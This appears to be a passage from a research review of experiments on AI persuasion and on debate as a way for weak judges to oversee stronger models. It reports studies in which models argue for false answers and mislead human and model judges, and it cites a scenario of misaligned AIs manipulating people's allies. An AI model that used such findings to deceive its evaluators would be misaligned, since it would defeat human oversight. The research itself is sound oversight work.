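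One possible reason was that the writers had not replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Under the simpler of two scoring rules, judges who saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who saw only the excerpts. The difference was not statistically significant.

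These judges could look at the story briefly themselves, so they needed the advocates less than Khan and colleagues' judges did. But the two teams' results are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Khan and colleagues also tried debates that consisted only of quotations. Their model judge was most accurate with these, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Much of the benefit of debate in these tests therefore seems to come from rival advocates searching the text for evidence, whereas free argument helped the side with the wrong answer more.

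### Questions with nothing hidden

If debate helps judges mainly by revealing evidence they can't otherwise see, it should help less when they can see everything the advocates can. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and science questions. All the judges were language models, most of them weaker than the advocates.

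Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On tasks with a hidden text, it also generally beat having the judge answer alone. On tasks without one, it helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did worse after reading a debate.

The link with skill was also weaker on questions with no hidden text. Every advocate did better when arguing for the right answer, but on these questions the advantage did not clearly grow with the advocate's overall rating. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to make advocates more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. Under the rating formula above, this would happen if selection helped both sides equally.

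Kenton and colleagues also point out that consultancy is an easy format to beat, because the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. When they let the consultant choose an answer, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, and judges then did better with the consultant than with a debate. But judges found the consultant about as convincing in the 12% of cases where it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly, whereas in debate they caught many more of the wrong choices.

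Another experiment suggests that hearing both sides helps judges more than the exchange between them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and with a single consultant. On easy questions, judges' accuracy was 82.5% with debate, 82.2% with two consultants and 73.5% with one. On hard questions it was 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%.

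*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's performance in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

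In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped only judges above a certain level of capability. A better critic may therefore do little to help a judge who cannot check the criticism. All these judges were models, so the threshold for people is unknown.

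### Human judges and claims about COVID-19

People often already have an opinion on a question, unlike judges who are asked about a story they don't know. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One concerned whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued in three rounds, citing sources the researchers supplied, and judges could ask questions. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

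| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference for sceptical judges was 5 points, which could be chance. Wrong consultants misled mainstream judges more easily. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, 60% of mainstream judges abandoned it, compared with 39% of sceptical judges.

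The average for consultancy hides two large effects that nearly cancel out. Combining the paper's figures by whether the consultant was right gives the following:

| Consultant argued for | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 62% | 84% | +22 points |
| Wrong answer | 61% | 37% | −24 points |

GPT-4o thus misled people about as much as it helped them, which resembles both the quiz results and the lack of a consistent truth advantage for conspiracy theories. Debate avoided most of the harm but also lost much of the benefit. If a consultant is right a share t of the time, and people trust it equally whatever t is, these figures imply that judges would be right about 37 + 47t per cent of the time. That equals debate's 70% when t is about 0.7, so a consultant that was right more often would have helped these judges more than debate did, provided that its errors were not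 concentrated on the most important questions.

The NeurIPS version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* extends the research to climate change. In the COVID-19 experiments, model judges did at least as well as people. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates when it judged without a persona, and after 78.5% when it played a person with a given background and beliefs and the advocates knew that background.

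### Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar science and technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer advocate, Claude Opus 4.5. Its experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as "mirror life", and included 507 human judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the arguments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The advocates had no hidden text to quote from.

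Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. On a related statement that the debate had not covered, 58.4% of people chose correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate. The group that made it started 10 points below the consultancy group, and an unusually low first score tends to rise on a second attempt anyway. Two more groups read debates and then discussed them with other judges. Before the discussion, their accuracy had risen by 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups is about 10 points.

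Combining several people's judgements helped more than discussion did. When group votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among people barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after.

After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Both models already chose the right answer most of the time without the debates, so their accuracy had less room to rise than people's and more room to fall.

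Each of these studies with human judges used only one model as the advocate, so they cannot show whether people judge more accurately as advocates improve. The gain was larger with Claude Opus 4.5 than with GPT-4o, but the questions were different and the people judging Claude's debates started with more wrong answers. The only direct evidence from human judges on the effect of advocate skill still comes from comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models and of GPT-4 with human debaters.

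### Verified quotations, short texts and known answers

On questions about stories, COVID-19 and unfamiliar technology, judges have done better with debate than with an adviser who is wrong half the time. Human judges were right after 88% of Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, but only 70% of debates about COVID-19 and 58% of those about technology. The questions differed in difficulty, but the judges in the later debates also had less evidence that they could trust completely.

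Khan and colleagues regard verified quotations as essential. Without them, an advocate could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Some expert work allows an equivalent check, such as running a piece of code or having a computer check a proof. In medicine, by contrast, an advocate can accurately quote a badly designed clinical trial, and the judge may need an expert's knowledge to see the problem.

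The stories were also short enough for an advocate to search completely, and a single passage could often settle the question. Judges needed to see little of the text. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the advocates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. This is encouraging for work based on long documents, if the decisive evidence fits into a few quotations. Even with these stories, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting in 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong. This problem is likely to be more common when a conclusion depends on dozens of scientific papers.

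Finally, the researchers knew the answers and kept only questions on which all careful readers had agreed, and one of the two options was always right. In expert work, both options may be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako found that when both were wrong, model judges tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible, and that reading a debate made this worse. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of their 16 conditions.

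When the correct answers are known, researchers can also check how often confident judges are right. In one set of Khan and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time. A person reviewing expert work without an answer key would not know which of these accuracy rates was closer to their own.

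## What the experiments share, where they differ, and what they imply for human judging

Researchers have tested persuasive models on opinions, quiz answers, conspiracy theories and hidden texts, with people or other models as the audience. The table compares the main experiments, and its last column refers to the three meanings of growth: a larger deceptive effect, a smaller truth advantage and a wider lead over human persuaders.

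| Experiment | Models | Was the conclusion false? | Outcome | Compared with | Growth it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's written arguments | Five Claude models | No, opinions | Shift on a 7-point scale | Human writers | Persuasion in general |
| Single messages on US policy | 24 models of different sizes | No, opinions | Agreement, 0–100 | People who read nothing; human writers | Persuasion in general |
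| Hackenburg and colleagues, British politics | 19 models | No, opinions | Attitude shift, 0–100 | Control group | Persuasion in general |
| Chen and colleagues, US policy | Seven models | No, opinions | Share on the model's side | Control group | Persuasion in general |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert contests | Six models | No, opinions | Attitude shift, 0–100 | Control group; five groups of humans | Lead over humans, on opinions |
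| Liu and colleagues, quiz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 | Half the time | Compliance, accuracy | People working alone; paid humans | All three, but only at one moment |
| Jones and colleagues' last experiment | GPT-5 | Some of the time | Agreement | Human persuaders | Truth advantage and lead, at one moment |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | GPT-4o and four newer models | Usually, when promoting a theory | Belief shift, 0–100 | Each person's earlier rating | Deceptive effect and truth advantage, between separate samples |
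| Khan and colleagues' debates | GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models | For one of the two advocates | Judges' accuracy | Judges with no help | Truth advantage, mostly with model judges |
| Dementaviciute and colleagues' false-answer test | 15 models | Yes | A model reader's answers | The other models | Deceptive effect on a model, not on people |

The studies that compared the most models had them argue about matters of opinion, while those that used false answers either tested few models or used a model as the audience. Nobody has had several generations of models argue for false answers to people drawn from the same pool.

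### Why the results do not form one trend line

The average effects are larger in the later experiments, but the experiments also differed in format and topic. In 2024, single messages from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Conversations moved people by about 9 points in the 2025 study of British politics and by 12.9 points in the 2026 contests with experts. Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 points, also in 2026.

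But the experiments changed along with the models. The later ones used conversations instead of single messages, and the expert contests also used the information prompt. Each of these had added a few points in the British study. The conspiracy experiments admitted only people who were unsure. These changes could have produced much of the rise even if the models had stayed the same.

The experiments also report effects in different units. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reported the effect of one persuasive conversation as 0.36 standard deviations on an attitude scale and as 21 percentage points on a question with two answers. The second figure looks much more impressive, although both describe the same conversations.

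Effects measured in standard deviations are also hard to compare, because the standard deviation depends on who was sampled. In the first conspiracy experiment, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points, or 1.19 standard deviations, which looks more than three times as large as Kalla's effect. Those figures imply a standard deviation of 11.4 points, which is small because the researchers had excluded everyone with a strong view. If the standard deviation had been 30 points, a plausible figure for people of all opinions, the same shift would be 0.45 standard deviations.

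Hölbling and colleagues tried to make results comparable by including only studies that tested models directly against human persuaders. Seven studies from 112 records qualified, with 12 results between them. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is not a detectable difference. But chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between results.

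The researchers detected no effect of model, format or topic when they examined each separately, but together the three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. After the researchers adjusted for the other factors, models did better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages, by 0.49 standard deviations, and better on health than on politics, by 0.22. The GPT-3 family also did better than the more capable GPT-4 family, by 0.22, whereas one would expect the reverse if persuasiveness simply rose with capability.

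These estimates are fragile because the statistical model has six adjustable numbers and only seven studies to fit, each with a different combination of model family, format and topic. It would fit almost any set of results closely, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that their model may be overfitted. Every GPT-3 result came from single messages and every Claude result from conversations, so the data barely separate the effect of the language model from the effect of the format. The formula also implies a lead of 0.44 for GPT-4 in conversations about health, a combination none of the studies tested.

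They also recalculated the average difference between humans and models as they added each study in order of date. The earliest results slightly favoured humans, and later ones brought the average to about zero. The researchers caution that this change may be due more to the move from single messages to conversation than to better models. Their search ended in May 2025. Only one of the seven studies, the quiz, scored people against known answers.

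### Reasons to expect further growth

Post-training, prompting and the amount of information a model supplies have all made models more persuasive. Developers keep improving post-training for other reasons, so persuasiveness may keep growing. A model that organises evidence better for a true conclusion can usually do the same for a false one, and the newer models in the conspiracy experiments had larger effects in both directions.

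Listeners do little to discourage false claims. In the expert contests, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on audiences. If so, a developer that trains a model on users' approval will get little warning when the model becomes better at defending mistakes.

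Experiments may also underestimate what models can do. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, contractors' ratings put the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum, the accounts they used reached about the 98th percentile for changing minds. Some accounts used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them is not a reliable estimate of how much ability OpenAI's test missed. But ethical rules prevent most experimenters from trying the methods a real deceiver would use.

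Future persuaders may also not be limited to a single conversation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that can influence someone's allies and social media as well as the person. It expresses doubt that truth would win out, because people often go along with what trusted people around them believe. No experiment in the table tests this kind of pressure, so the argument rests on human history rather than measurements of models.

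### Reasons to expect a plateau, or little effect outside experiments

Increases in model size add less and less persuasiveness, and the reader's time may limit how much a model can gain by supplying more information. In the expert contests, an unrestricted model wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation of 14 minutes. Reading them takes about eight minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and the person also has to write replies. A future model could choose better arguments, but it could not fit in many more unless people agreed to longer conversations.

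A separate argument is that persuasiveness in experiments matters little elsewhere. Linch places current AI "somewhere between the median human level and median professional human level" at persuasion. This can be consistent with the victory over champion debaters because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships and moving mass opinion. Linch also gives more weight to a general impression that AI has limited influence in the world than to experiments in contrived settings.

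Tadepalli looks for that influence in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet Democrats outperformed the polls in key races by about four points. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% of those contacted replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

The texting figures show why reach matters so much. Of 100,000 voters contacted, 1,700 would reply and between 170 and 340 would stay for an hour. If the chatbot then won over 20% of those who stayed, roughly the best effect that Chen and colleagues found in August 2025, it would convert 34 to 68 people. Persuading everyone who stayed would multiply that result by only five, while getting all 100,000 to stay could multiply it by several hundred.

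The rest of the election evidence is weaker. Some of it concerns advertisements made with AI rather than conversations with AI. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two large studies, puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point and argues that AI conversation works on a different scale. Polls that missed by four points in the other direction also could not detect a half-point gain for Republicans. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using texts to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so a short exchange was not always a failure.

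Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. This suggests that they failed to find an audience, so the scores are little evidence of what would have happened if they had. OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that persuading is easier than getting someone's attention or shifting a settled view. Simon compares a 10-point change to someone mildly opposed to beer becoming lukewarm about it but still preferring wine. Reaching people also still costs money, even with cheap software. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

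Two results suggest that models can sometimes change settled views and that their effects aren't always small. In the expert contests, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, though these people may not have held their views strongly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on people's behaviour as well as their attitudes. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that the two effects can be uncorrelated, so a model that is better at changing attitudes is not necessarily better at changing behaviour.

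The best test of the gap is Kalla's field experiment, in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation.

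The open conversation worked well, so the participants were clearly not unusually stubborn. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, since chatbots cannot force users into such conversations. The subject may have come up too seldom for the quiet arguments to have a cumulative effect, but that would also be true of most people's use of chatbots. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case about elections at present.

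The models' lead over humans also fades. Five to 10 months after the expert contests, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect, and the models were only 1.5 points ahead (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

### Survey participants and paid evaluators

People who check a model's work for a living have to read what it writes, like Kalla's participants during the open conversation, so the difficulty of getting attention does not protect them. They also decide soon after reading, before the persuasive effect has had much time to fade. The arguments that make AI persuasion look weak in elections therefore offer little reassurance here. But evaluators differ from survey participants in other ways, some of which should make them harder to mislead.

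Expertise probably helps judges, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments tested specialists judging false claims in their own field. The models' lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and quiz takers who knew the answer could catch a lie. But knowing a lot about an issue such as pensions does not make a survey participant a professional, and most mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study gave up a correct answer when a single consultant argued against it. An expert's advantage should shrink as models take on work that the expert could not do.

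Giving judges more time should also help, but nobody has varied it while keeping the arguments the same. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies gave people less chance to think of objections. The models had less effect when the researchers slowed them down, but the researchers also shortened the replies. An evaluator with an afternoon can reread a doubtful passage, but one who earns a fixed fee per answer may spend less time on it than the two to three minutes quiz takers had.

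The experiments provide the least evidence about access to sources. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that they would exclude anyone who used web search or AI tools, so their results apply to people without the most obvious defence. In Khan and colleagues' tests, judges who could read the whole story were right at least 89% of the time, which suggests that sources help a great deal when they settle the question. It is unknown how much they help when the judge must first find the right source, or when the persuader recommends which ones to read.

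Repeated exposure to a model can make people more or less wary of it. Quiz takers became warier of Claude over ten questions, but in Jones and colleagues' experiments people learned to distrust an unreliable model only when they found out the correct answers. Evaluators should therefore become more resistant to false arguments if someone regularly shows them their mistakes. Without that feedback, long experience with a model that is usually right could make them less careful. Nobody has followed evaluators for months to see which happens.

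Liu and colleagues offered quiz takers a bonus for being among the most accurate, but Claude still misled many of them. The experiment had no group without the bonus, so it cannot show whether the money helped. Evaluators could have stronger reasons to be careful, such as a professional reputation, or weaker ones if their employer rewards speed.

Evaluators also know that they are dealing with an AI, which may make them easier to persuade. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a model tried to change people's opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more than those who thought it was a person. They also argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. An evaluator whose job is to find faults may not respond this way. The experiments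 did not include evaluators, and the topics were trivial.

Warnings can restore some of the resistance. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short message describing the model as biased against the person's party reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who saw the warning pushed back more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that brief instruction gives some protection.

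However, the model in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was correcting errors, so the warning made accurate corrections less persuasive. If a warning weakened all of Claude's advice in the quiz by 28%, its truthful advice would raise accuracy by 8.8 points instead of 12.2, and its deceptive advice would lower it by 10.9 instead of 15.1. The advice would still have to be truthful about 55% of the time to do no net harm, because the gain and loss shrink by the same proportion. A warning improves judgement only if it makes people more sceptical of false advice than of true advice.

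### Opposing advocates and honest mistakes

If models become more persuasive in general, the effect cancels out between two equally skilled opponents, but it makes a single adviser's wrong advice more harmful. The larger deceptive effects of newer models are therefore a greater concern for a judge with one adviser, while the advantage of arguing for the true answer matters more in a debate.

Much ordinary evaluation fits neither case. A rater who compares two answers from the same model sees opposing arguments only if the answers disagree. If both contain the same mistake, the rater sees no argument for the correct answer. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises a similar concern about debates, since the second AI may not be able to catch the first one's lies.

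Most experiments also tell the model to mislead, whereas evaluators will more often encounter a model that has made a mistake. Safeguards against deception do not help with such mistakes. GPT-5.2 usually declined to promote a conspiracy theory on request, but nothing prompts a model to refuse when its answer has not been identified as false. Telling a model to use only accurate claims fails for the same reason.

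In other respects an honest mistake should be easier to find. A model that has the right answer can leave out whatever points to it, while a mistaken model may include its faulty step, which anyone can then check. How convincing people would find such a mistake is an open question. The closest evidence is from Kenton and colleagues' experiments with model judges, where a consultant was about as convincing when it had chosen the wrong answer itself as when it had chosen the right one.

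Models also tend to make honest mistakes on hard questions. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and its reviewer knows 70% of all the answers. The reviewer would recognise about seven of the errors if they were spread at random, but only about three if they were on questions where the reviewer knows 30% of the answers. Experiments that assign wrong answers at random, as the quiz did, may therefore overstate how well judges catch errors.

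### An experiment that would measure the trend directly

The quiz by Liu and colleagues comes closest to the missing experiment, which would measure whether models argue more convincingly for false positions as they become more capable. That experiment would keep the quiz's known answers, control group and random assignment of right and wrong answers. It would add successive models from the same developer, all tested in the same weeks on the same questions, with judges drawn from one pool. Testing a family of open models with identical post-training would isolate the effect of size.

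People working alone should get about half the questions right, so that truthful and deceptive advice have equal room to change the result. The researchers should keep the questions private, or newer models may have seen them in training. Every model should receive the right answer in advance, because otherwise a newer model could look more persuasive only because it knew more. Including human persuaders with the same word limit would show whether the models' lead over people was growing, and adding a second group of judges with web access would show whether access to sources protects people from deception.

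For each model, the researchers would measure accuracy after truthful advice (A_T) and deceptive advice (A_D), and compare both with accuracy in the control group (A_0):

deceptive effect = A_0 − A_D

truth advantage = (A_T − A_0) − (A_0 − A_D) = A_T + A_D − 2A_0

If the deceptive effect and the gain from truthful advice rose together, models would be getting more persuasive in general, but if only the deceptive effect rose, the truth advantage would shrink and judges would have more reason to worry. The researchers would also have to report how often each model attempted to deceive and, where possible, use versions that don't refuse, so that better safeguards were not mistaken for a loss of skill.

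Such an experiment is feasible. When two models face the same questions and the same pool of judges, the control group's results cancel out in the comparison between them. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the deceptive effect requires about 1,600 answers per model under deceptive advice. Detecting a 5-point change in the truth advantage takes about 3,100 answers per model under each kind of advice, because the truth advantage combines two uncertain results. For five models, that is about 31,000 answers, or 3,100 judges answering ten questions each. The actual number would be somewhat higher because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, but still far fewer than the 42,357 participants in the British study of political conversations.

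Studying honest mistakes would require an extra condition, in which the model is not given the right answer and defends whichever answer it chooses. Comparing generations would be harder in this condition, because a newer model makes fewer mistakes, and on different questions. The fairest comparison would use only questions that both models get wrong. As models improve, fewer questions with settled answers will meet this requirement, and researchers will have to turn to problems on which experts disagree.
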